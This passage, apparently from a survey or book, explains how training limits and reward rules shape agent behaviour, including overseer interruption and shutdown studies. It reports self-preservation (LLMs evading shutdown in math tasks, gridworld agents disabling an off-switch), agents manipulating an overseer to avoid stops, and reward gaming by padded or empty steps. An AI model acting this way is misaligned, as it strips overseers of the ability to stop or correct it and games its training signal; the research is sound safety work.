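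*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and any other answer −1. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question, of which eight are correct, four are wrong and four are cut off by the length limit. The average reward is 0, and training discourages the unfinished answers as strongly as the wrong ones, even if some were about to reach the right result.

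*DAPO* first left cut-off answers out of the update, a method it calls overlong filtering. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. It then added a penalty for length. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and beyond that the deduction grows steadily until it reaches 1 at the limit of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, earns 0.5 instead of 1. This penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%, and two further changes to the training method brought it to 50%.

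The team added these changes one after another, so the gains might have differed in another order. They may also depend on the task. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both remedies with a much smaller model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and neither was effective. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because it removed the penalty for exceeding the limit.

### Penalties shorten answers and filtering lengthens them

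Filtering creates its own incentive, because training still discourages wrong answers but no longer discourages responses that run out of tokens before giving an answer. On a question it is likely to get wrong, the model therefore does better by running out of tokens than by answering, which is a mild form of the incentive behind goal avoidance.

The results in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on models that write code, fit this explanation. When training ignored a larger share of the cut-off answers, answers grew faster and came closer to the limit. When it ignored all of them, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was more stable and gave better final results when it ignored only some of the cut-off answers, and only if they weren't repetitive and hadn't given an incorrect result.

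Penalising cut-off answers has the opposite effect. *Learning on the Job* (2025) found it important not to penalise them, because the penalty discouraged the model from using all the text it could process. In *PAEC* (2026), which set a limit of only 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of answers early in training were cut off, but the share soon fell to a low level as the model adapted. A falling share of cut-off answers can therefore mean that the model has learned to be concise, or that it has given up longer reasoning that would have helped. *PAEC* acknowledges that a higher limit might have benefited models that rely on long reasoning.

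Some designers use the limit to get shorter answers, but a strict limit alone doesn't reliably teach a model to be brief. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a chosen length and 0 for everything else, and cites evidence that this simple rule can work very well with a suitable training objective. A similar rule failed badly in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), even though it applied only to questions the model had already mastered. Training became unstable and answers grew longer on average, many of them with meaningless repetition.

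### Turn limits and early answers

Language models that use tools work in turns. They request an action, such as enlarging part of an image, receive the result and decide what to do next. A limit on turns can teach them to stop looking too soon.

The clearest evidence comes from Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, who trained a model to find small details in large images. It had at most six turns in training, and more than 20% of its early attempts hit a limit. Under ordinary GRPO, these attempts received zero reward, and the model learned to answer earlier. Lai and colleagues then left such attempts out of the update and compared the results:

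| | Zero reward at the limit | Left out of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard images | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy on medium images | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy on easy images | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| Average turns in correct attempts | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The rest of the training was the same, so this is good evidence that the treatment of the limit caused the early answers. The gain was largest on the hard images, where extra searching helps most. The final model, trained with only six turns, also kept improving when Lai and colleagues allowed it up to 32 in use. *Video-o3* (2026), which applies a similar approach to long videos, adopted the same rule.

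But this model has no information about how many turns it may use, and it does badly when it gets only a few. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy on the hard images was 48.0% with 32 turns and 26.5% with four. It often requested another look at the image when it had no turns left, so it gave no answer.

Their remedy resembles Pardo and colleagues' clock. The prompt includes the number of turns the model has, which varies from 4 to 12 during training. If the model requests a tool on its last turn, the program withdraws the request, prompts the model for its best answer and scores the result. The new model reached 39.0% with four turns and 48.1% with 32, so it learned to finish in time without losing the ability to search for longer. Training only the forced final answer worked less well than training the whole attempt, perhaps because a model with few turns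 also has to search differently from the start.

The same choice arises in training coding agents. The agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) has 60 turns in training and 150 in tests, where the extra turns give it more room to check and submit its work. It has to submit its solution in a separate step, and a run that exceeds the limit counts as truncated. *FrogNano* (2026) gives half the usual reward if an agent solves its task but reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time.

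That compromise makes finishing worthwhile only if a completed solution earns more than 0.5. *FrogNano* also reduces the reward for long solutions, to 1 − α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens the agent wrote, N is the number it can write without a deduction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α were 0.2, a completed solution longer than about 12 times N would earn less than 0.5. If the limits allowed a solution that long, an agent that had already solved the task would then earn more by running into the limit than by finishing.

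### Giving up with room to spare

Some language models hurry or give up when a limit only seems close. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in a model that tracks its own context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The model cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of room, even with plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, restored normal behaviour by giving the model a window of a million tokens and using only 200,000 of them.

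*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour, known as context anxiety, in six models released in 2025. The models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and every problem fitted within their token limits. Even so, in 73% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up and cited a lack of room. The share was 66% for DeepSeek R1 but only 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, when a model expressed such doubts, its accuracy was 15 percentage points lower and its correct answers were 54% longer.

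Models that expressed these doubts also overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues see overestimation as a cause of giving up. But they asked for the estimates after the models had answered, so giving up could instead have affected the estimates.

Neither source tests whether token limits in training taught the models this habit. Lai and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible, because a small change in how training treated a limit made a model answer early. But the models could also have picked up the habit from text in which people or other models complain about limits.

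Further training can reduce how often a model's solutions mention a lack of room. Igbinedion and colleagues trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such remarks, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. The rate of these remarks fell from 63% to 34% on seven-disk puzzles and from 28% to 12% on five-disk puzzles, where accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. In a separate comparison, training on all correct solutions, including those with such remarks, reduced accuracy on five-disk puzzles to 47%.

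## Learning to avoid being stopped by an overseer

A time limit cuts off every agent at the same step, but a person watching a robot usually stops it because of something it did. If reward ends when the person steps in, training pushes the agent away from whatever triggers the intervention. The agent may learn to stop doing what the person dislikes, which is useful, or to keep doing it while making intervention less likely, which is harmful.

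Suppose the charging robot now carries parcels along a corridor. It earns 1 point per step at full speed, and γ is 0.9. An overseer considers this speed dangerous and has a 10% chance on each step of stopping the robot, which ends the episode. Driving fast is therefore worth about 5.26, the same as standing still under the ten-step time limit. Driving slowly earns only 0.8 points per step, but she hardly ever stops the robot at that speed, so it is worth about 8. The robot learns to slow down, as she wanted.

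Now suppose the robot can also make the overseer very unlikely to intervene, which takes two steps without reward. Doing this and then driving fast has a discounted return of about 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, slightly more than slowing down, so training favours the harmful response. The robot's return depends on how likely a stop is, but not on the reason for it.

If every reward is negative, the agent instead has an incentive to get itself stopped, as the pendulum agents learned to fail quickly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes Martin and colleagues' model of this case, in which the best policy is to enter an inescapable "death" state immediately.

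### Learning what a passenger dislikes

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied how an agent can learn an overseer's wishes from stops alone. In their model, every action has a cost that the agent can't observe. The costs add up during the episode, and the chance of a stop on a given step is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where C is the total cost so far and b represents the overseer's tolerance. If b is 4 and each mistake costs 1, the chance is about 2% before any mistakes, 12% after two and 50% after four. Good behaviour can have a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes.

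The agent can't tell from a stop which earlier action caused it, but steps without a stop also provide information. The learning method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to assign a cost to each step so that the total predicts when stops occur. It adds the estimated running total to the agent's observations, so the agent can act more carefully after several mistakes. It also replaces the fixed discount factor with the estimated chance of getting through each step without a stop. When the networks' cost estimates differ, TermPG uses the lowest, so the agent keeps trying actions whose costs are still uncertain.

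Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game, where the agent changed lanes on an endless road and earned reward for overtaking. In one version, the road had coins that the imaginary passenger disliked, and collecting them made a stop more likely. TermPG earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary policy-gradient method and 5.9 for the same method with a fixed penalty for each stop.

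In another version, five people watched recorded drives and ended them in situations of "continual discomfort", which produced 512 terminations. A model trained on these decisions then took the passenger's role. TermPG earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary method and 7.4 for the ordinary method with a penalty. A variant of TermPG that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward earned 11.8. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the people never supervised the trained agents. The scores measure reward from overtaking, not a real passenger's comfort.

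Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward may seem to conflict but are "in fact, aligned", because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true of the agent's two incentives but leaves out what the overseer wants. In the game, the agent can avoid stops only by driving differently, so the overseer benefits too. In the corridor, the robot that influences its overseer also survives longer and earns more, but it still drives at a speed she considers dangerous.

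Even an agent that can't influence its overseer may accept being stopped. If slow driving earned only 0.5 points per step, driving slowly would be worth 5 points, and the robot would drive fast and risk being stopped. Near the end of a fixed-length episode, a stop loses the agent little future reward, so it has little reason to avoid one.

### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

Another approach is to remove the incentive to avoid stops. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning during a stop may not be enough, because ending the trial still limits the agent's total reward. It proposes moving the agent into a simulation where it keeps collecting reward. In the corridor, recording the stop as a truncation would have a similar effect. Fast driving would be worth 10, so the robot would gain nothing by preventing stops, but it would also have no reason to slow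 down.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions give the robot an incentive to stay indoors, although the outdoor job is more important.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions, for example with an instruction to back away from a cliff. They call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the learner bootstraps. Two common rules both estimate Q(s, a), the return after taking action a in state s, but use different targets:

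- **Q-learning:** target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action in the next state
- **Sarsa:** target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action that actually follows

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states, pictured here as rooms. A robot in room 1 can stay and earn 0.9 or go to room 2 and earn 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, the best policy earns 1 on every step, for a total discounted reward of 2, while staying in room 1 forever yields 1.8. But in room 2, an overseer interrupts the robot at least half the time and makes it take an action that earns nothing.

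If we start from the values without interruptions, the best action in room 2 is worth 2 and the action the overseer forces is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning's target for going to room 2 is always 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best action even when the overseer forces another. Sarsa's target is 2 after a visit without an interruption and 1.5 after a visit with one. Its average is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying, so Sarsa learns to avoid room 2, where the interruptions happen.

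Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, during an interruption, its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so interruptions must be random at first and can become near-certain only gradually.

Q-learning is also no longer indifferent to being stopped if the program records a stop as a termination, because the lost reward then lowers the estimated values of the actions that led to the stop.

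Researchers often explain the difference between the two rules by saying that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows, while Sarsa is on-policy. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict how a learner responds to interruptions. The modified Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. The response depends on what the learning objective assumes about the next action:

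| Learning objective | Next action in the target | Incentive created by interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | None |
| Modified Sarsa | Action from the agent's own policy | None |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Action actually carried out | Reach states with fewer interruptions |
| Direct search for the highest total reward | No separate target | Reach such states, and adopt a policy that triggers fewer interruptions |

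The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the last two as learners that try to disable their off-switch.

### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted. The agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with each step. When it enters one of the corridor's cells, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a total of −100. A button disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a detour. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, counts only episodes without an interruption, so by this measure the detour wastes steps.

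Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each, in 20 runs, and left out the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method related to policy gradients, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. With A2C, avoiding interruptions again aligned with earning reward, but the agent did both by removing the overseer's ability to stop it.

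Rainbow's success depended on the program recording the action that the agent carried out during an interruption, rather than the one it had selected. Otherwise, the agent would have learned that moving towards the goal often fails in that cell, and its estimate for the corridor would have fallen.

Another of the environments shows a drawback of indifference. The agent can earn 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it computes its targets as if it will take the best action afterwards. It learns to avoid the whisky when it uses Sarsa's update rule instead. Langlois and Everitt similarly warn that a learner that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

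### Comparing only episodes of equal length

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose a reward rule that works with such methods. They want the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one run from the start to shutdown. They define a preference as reliably choosing one option over another. The agent should choose at random between trajectories of different lengths.

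Their test environments are small grids with coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent makes 64 runs in a series, but it can't observe how long its earlier runs lasted. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin is

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

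The last factor divides the coin's value, c, by m, the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The best short run and the best long run therefore both score 1, which removes the usual advantage of a longer episode. N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has made seven long runs and three short ones. Another perfect long run then earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23.

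The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible whichever it chooses. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward rule does both. They call the rule DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses equally between two. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of the run. Ten agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Ten agents trained on the plain coin values scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and they almost always delayed shutdown. The two groups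 learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

In a complicated task, a designer may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by it. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### From random choices to accepting shutdown

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. The proposal therefore depends on a further argument about uncertain situations, where an action changes only the probability of each trajectory length. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, under some additional conditions, the desired preferences lead to a property called Neutrality+. If two options allow the same possible lengths, the agent chooses the one with the higher value of

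Σ u(X | l),

where u(X | l) is the value of option X if the run has length l. The sum leaves out how likely each length is, so the agent acts as if it can't affect when it will be shut down. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent without this property to someone who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it.

A neutral corridor robot wouldn't influence the overseer, because doing so loses it two steps of reward at any given episode length. But it wouldn't slow down either, because driving fast earns more than driving slowly at every length. Neutrality removes both the harmful and the useful response to stops, so the designer has to put the overseer's wishes into the reward in some other way. The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. If it had none, a neutral agent would have no reason not to resist.

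Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and a small language model in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained networks with two algorithms, A2C and PPO, and tested them on 200 new grids. DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0 and about 0.65. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, so DReST's randomness may have kept its agents from fitting those grids too closely.

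The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read descriptions of grids and chose among five courses of action. After training on 400 prompts, it had a neutrality of 0.97 and perfect usefulness on 1,000 new prompts. It took much longer than an ordinary model to become perfectly useful.

Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The alternative kept the oversight and brought more reward for a run of a given length. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, which is further evidence that earning reward can conflict with respecting an overseer. The DReST model did so 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but a model with Neutrality+ should have chosen the alternative almost every time. The DReST model's rate is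 about what we would expect if it chose at random, as it had learned to do with trajectory lengths.

### Whether neutrality costs too much

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are sometimes worth having. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent extends the run and takes both, while a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent gives up at most half the reward it could have earned, but with ten equally likely lengths it could give up as much as 90%.

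The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They expect, but have not yet tested, that agents with Neutrality+ would also be useful in the everyday sense, because these agents would behave like ordinary ones that can't affect when they are shut down.

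Neutrality may also be as hard to instil reliably as good goals, in which case it would be a poor safeguard against bad ones. Thornley and colleagues think it should be easier, because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward. The experiments with new grids and prompts partly support this, but the overseer test shows that the trained behaviour doesn't yet carry over in the way the theory requires.

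Thorstad also doubts that the loss of performance is necessary. An agent that considers human preferences could treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them both to comply and how to carry out the shutdown. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour. The models may have kept working because they had been told to finish the problems,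 not because training had taught them to avoid being stopped.

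## Language models that keep working instead of finishing

Training can teach a language model to keep working and put off its answer if every step earns a reward.

### Why step scores favour long answers

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working in steps and then gives an answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards by where in the response they arrive. An **outcome reward** comes once, at the end of the response, and depends on the result, while a **process reward** comes at the end of each step and depends on that step. Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second program trained on labelled examples to score whether a step is correct, often from 0 to 1.

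Process rewards score each step of a language model's work, which gives information about which steps helped that an outcome reward doesn't. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize the sum of these scores. If no score is below zero, another step can never lower the sum, while giving the answer ends the chance to raise it. The model can therefore learn to keep adding steps instead of answering. The positive reward formula in imitation learning caused survival bias in the same way.

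Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a useful step scores 0.9, and a padded step, which is true but contributes nothing, scores 0.6. Suppose also that rewards are undiscounted, as is common in training language models.

| Response | Step scores | Reward for the answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful steps, correct answer | 3.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Ten padded steps, wrong answer | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
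| Four useful and ten padded steps, correct answer | 9.6 | 1 | 10.6 |

Eight padded steps are enough to outscore the good solution, or 15 if a correct answer earns 5 points instead of 1. A model scores highest by solving the problem, padding for as long as it can and answering just before it runs out of tokens, like the robot that looped beside its dock until the last step. Padding therefore need not make a model less accurate in principle, but it did in the first detailed study of the problem.

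### Steps that say nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. It received 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for each step, called a process reward. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard test. Training on the final result alone raised this to 30.6%. With process rewards added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

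The responses had become much longer, with many more steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first steps were "Understand pattern", which the process reward model scored at 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later, it was writing steps that consisted of an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). These scores were much lower but still positive, so even these steps added to the return. The response had a return of 146.42, which takes at least 147 steps because no step can score more than 1.

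This comes close to goal avoidance, since the model lost more than half of its initial accuracy while its return rose. But a correct answer after all the padding would have earned another 5 points, so the reward rule favoured padding but not wrong answers. The model seems to have stopped solving problems because it had learned to write padding instead.

Gao and colleagues also tested the reward rule directly by adding empty or repeated steps to correct solutions. Process rewards strongly favoured the padded versions. Subtracting a constant penalty for each step did not reliably reverse this. The penalty must exceed the score of a padded step, and the padded step "Understand pattern" scored as high as any useful step could. Dividing the total score by the number of steps also failed in some cases, because a model can raise its average by repeating its best sentence.

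### Clipping the scores or taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. If sₖ is the score of step k, its reward is

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0).

With η = 0.7, each useful step in the example above gets a reward of 0 and each padded step gets −0.1, so ten padded steps lower the total by 1. A padded step that scores above the threshold also gets 0, so adding it doesn't change the total.

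The second correction, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁.

The last step before the answer keeps its whole score, and the answer itself gets only the reward for being correct. Suppose four useful steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Their rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.9, which add up to 0.9. Now insert ten padded steps, each scoring 0.6, before the answer. The fourth step's reward drops to 0.3, the first nine padded steps earn zero, and the tenth earns 0.6. The total is still 0.9. Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first score is left, however many steps follow. (Delta is a relative of potential-based shaping, an older way of adding rewards that cancel.)

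However, the cancellation doesn't fully remove the incentive to keep working. A learning algorithm typically credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. Gao and colleagues prove that a working step's credit is its own score plus the reward for the answer, while the answer step's credit is only the reward for the answer. So at any point, writing one more step that scores 0.6 still brings 0.6 more credit than answering, because the matching deduction falls on a step the model has already written. This advantage doesn't accumulate, and it is small compared with the 5 points for a correct answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes it, since no clipped score is above zero.

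The combination also did best in the experiment:

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Final result only | 30.6% |
| Final result and raw process rewards | 11.2% |
| Final result and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final result and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final result, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The corrections clearly prevented the damage, but the corrected process rewards may not have been worth using. Across six models, they changed accuracy on MATH by less than one percentage point compared with rewarding only the final result, and one model's accuracy fell. The benefit was larger when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token, but it never reached two points on MATH.

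### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a process reward model that could punish mistakes with negative scores. The models still learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem and never solve it. In *Stop Summation*, the researchers attribute this to adding up the rewards across steps.

One response from their training runs shows how. The problem was to rotate one complex number around another, and the response's nine steps scored 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The first three steps were preliminary thinking, and the other six tried to solve the problem and made several mistakes. Each step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The thinking steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training on this response therefore makes the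 thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, including the two that scored well. If the response had stopped after the third step, it would have earned a total of 2.71 instead of 2.54.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. People who use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions often judge each one by its worst step, on the view that a solution is only as good as its weakest part. In training, the return from step t of a response with n steps becomes

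G(t) = the lowest of rₜ, …, rₙ, up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it.

In the example, the first seven steps now have a return of −0.70 and the last two have a return of 0. The agent is no longer rewarded for thinking that leads to a bad solution. The return also stays within the range of a single score, so a hundred padded steps at 0.6 give no higher a return than one.

An ordinary training program can use this rule without other changes if each score is first multiplied by a weight:

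rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

Lowering the setting T puts more of the weight on the worst step. At T = 0.1, which Cheng and colleagues chose for training, the nine weighted scores add up to about −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

On the Qwen2.5-Math models, training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had a reward for the right answer. By step 80, average scores had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. This is strong evidence against the sum, although the curves comparing the two rules cover only this family of models.

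Cheng and colleagues then compared sources of reward on three base models, using the minimum for all process rewards. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Base model | Before training | Process rewards only | Final result only | Process rewards, with answers checked for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
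| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as checking every final answer, and they reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two did best on all three models, but the lead behind the highest figure, 53.3, comes almost entirely from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the three kinds of training gave that model almost the same average. The table shows the best version saved during each run, so it doesn't show what happened later.

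### Answers with one step or none

Every run trained on process rewards alone eventually failed, even with the minimum. In the run Cheng and colleagues plot, the share of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all.

Cheng and colleagues trace this to the process reward model, which scores a step using only the text up to that point. It can't account for whether a solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mistake. Using the minimum also encourages this behavior, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If nothing checks the answer, a model does best by writing something harmless and stopping. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

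Some models instead put their whole response into a single step. The cause was the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to judge whether a response did better than usual. One version subtracted the average step score once for every step. If two responses had the same total process reward, the one with more steps had more subtracted, so the model learned to use only one step. Cheng and colleagues solved this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, so that splitting the same text into fewer steps brought no advantage.

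The sum can therefore reward a model for not reaching its answer, while the minimum can reward it for not starting.

### Agents that take more and more turns

When a language model uses tools, padding can take the form of unnecessary commands. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe a model from Tencent with 122 billion parameters that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. A task might be to find a fault in a program, repair it and prove that the repair works. When the agent finishes, a set of automatic tests checks the result, and the reward is

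r = P/20,

where P is the number of tests passed. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns only 0.1. Yang and colleagues chose the number rather than the share because they had designed harder tasks to have more tests.

The agent gets this reward once, at the end, and nothing for individual turns. Because there is no discounting, a command that achieves nothing doesn't reduce the reward. As long as the agent has some chance of passing another test, it has a reason to continue until it is likely to break something or run out of time. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues observed uncontrolled growth in the number of turns. They tried several ways to penalize length. With one of these, an additive penalty, the number of turns grew past 50 without levelling off.

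As the 122-billion-parameter model trained on the plain test count, its average number of turns rose from 10.4 to about 20.7, then levelled off after step 60. Meanwhile, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks it had not trained on, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

The two sets of experiments were not a controlled comparison of size, so it is too early to conclude that larger models are immune. The training system also started 560 attempts at a time, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. Yang and colleagues use this to save time, but it keeps the slowest attempts, which probably include many of the longest, out of the training data. This may have limited growth in the number of turns, lowered the measured average, or both.

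### Telling extra work from padding

Yang and colleagues think the larger model's extra turns were real work, because the number of turns levelled off and rose together with the number of tests passed. The final agent's results partly support this. The agent averaged 94.4 turns per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times as many as before reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

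On six tasks that it failed, the agent used between 164 and 473 turns before time ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, used between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks, although it had more room for text and could reason at length before acting. Inefficient searching explains the agent's long failures better than padding does, because the reward gives no credit for an idle turn. Eleven of the agent's failed attempts passed some of the tests.

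Lost information can also lengthen an attempt. In one campaign, the agents were supposed to summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, but a wrong setting caused 98.3% of full summaries to fail, leaving only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work they had already done, and the average length rose from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have punished the agents for the extra turns without restoring the lost history.

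The number of turns alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent is padding. A more direct check would be to remove the suspicious turns from a recorded attempt, rerun the remaining commands and see whether the same tests pass. If they do, the removed turns contributed nothing to the result, except perhaps information the agent needed to choose its later commands. Finding out whether training had encouraged those turns would still require looking at the reward rule.

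### Making long attempts worth less

Some training recipes reduce the reward for slow work. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, train customer-service agents whose tools sometimes fail, so that they have to try again, switch to another tool or pass the case on to a person. A completed task earns 1 point, multiplied by

max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 12)),

where n is the number of turns. The first 12 turns are free and each further turn takes off 0.02, so a task that takes 20 turns earns 0.84. An uncompleted task earns up to 0.3 points, depending on how many of the required actions the agent carried out. This partial credit rewards progress, but an agent can't increase it indefinitely by adding steps.

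The discount applies only to completed tasks, which greatly reduces the incentive to quit. If every turn instead deducted 0.02 points whether or not the agent succeeded, an agent that needed 20 more turns would lose 0.4 points. It would do better to give up if its chance of success was below 40%. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a long failure scores no lower than a short one, so even a small chance of success is worth pursuing. Episodes last at most 25 steps, so if each step counts as a turn, a completed task earns at least 0.74 points, well above the most that a failure can earn. *FrogNano*'s rule, described earlier, does not guarantee this.

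The discount can still encourage an agent to hurry. Finishing in 15 turns instead of 20 raises the reward from 0.84 to 0.94. Ignoring partial credit, an agent certain to succeed in 20 turns would gain by taking the faster route if that route's risk of failure were below about 10%.

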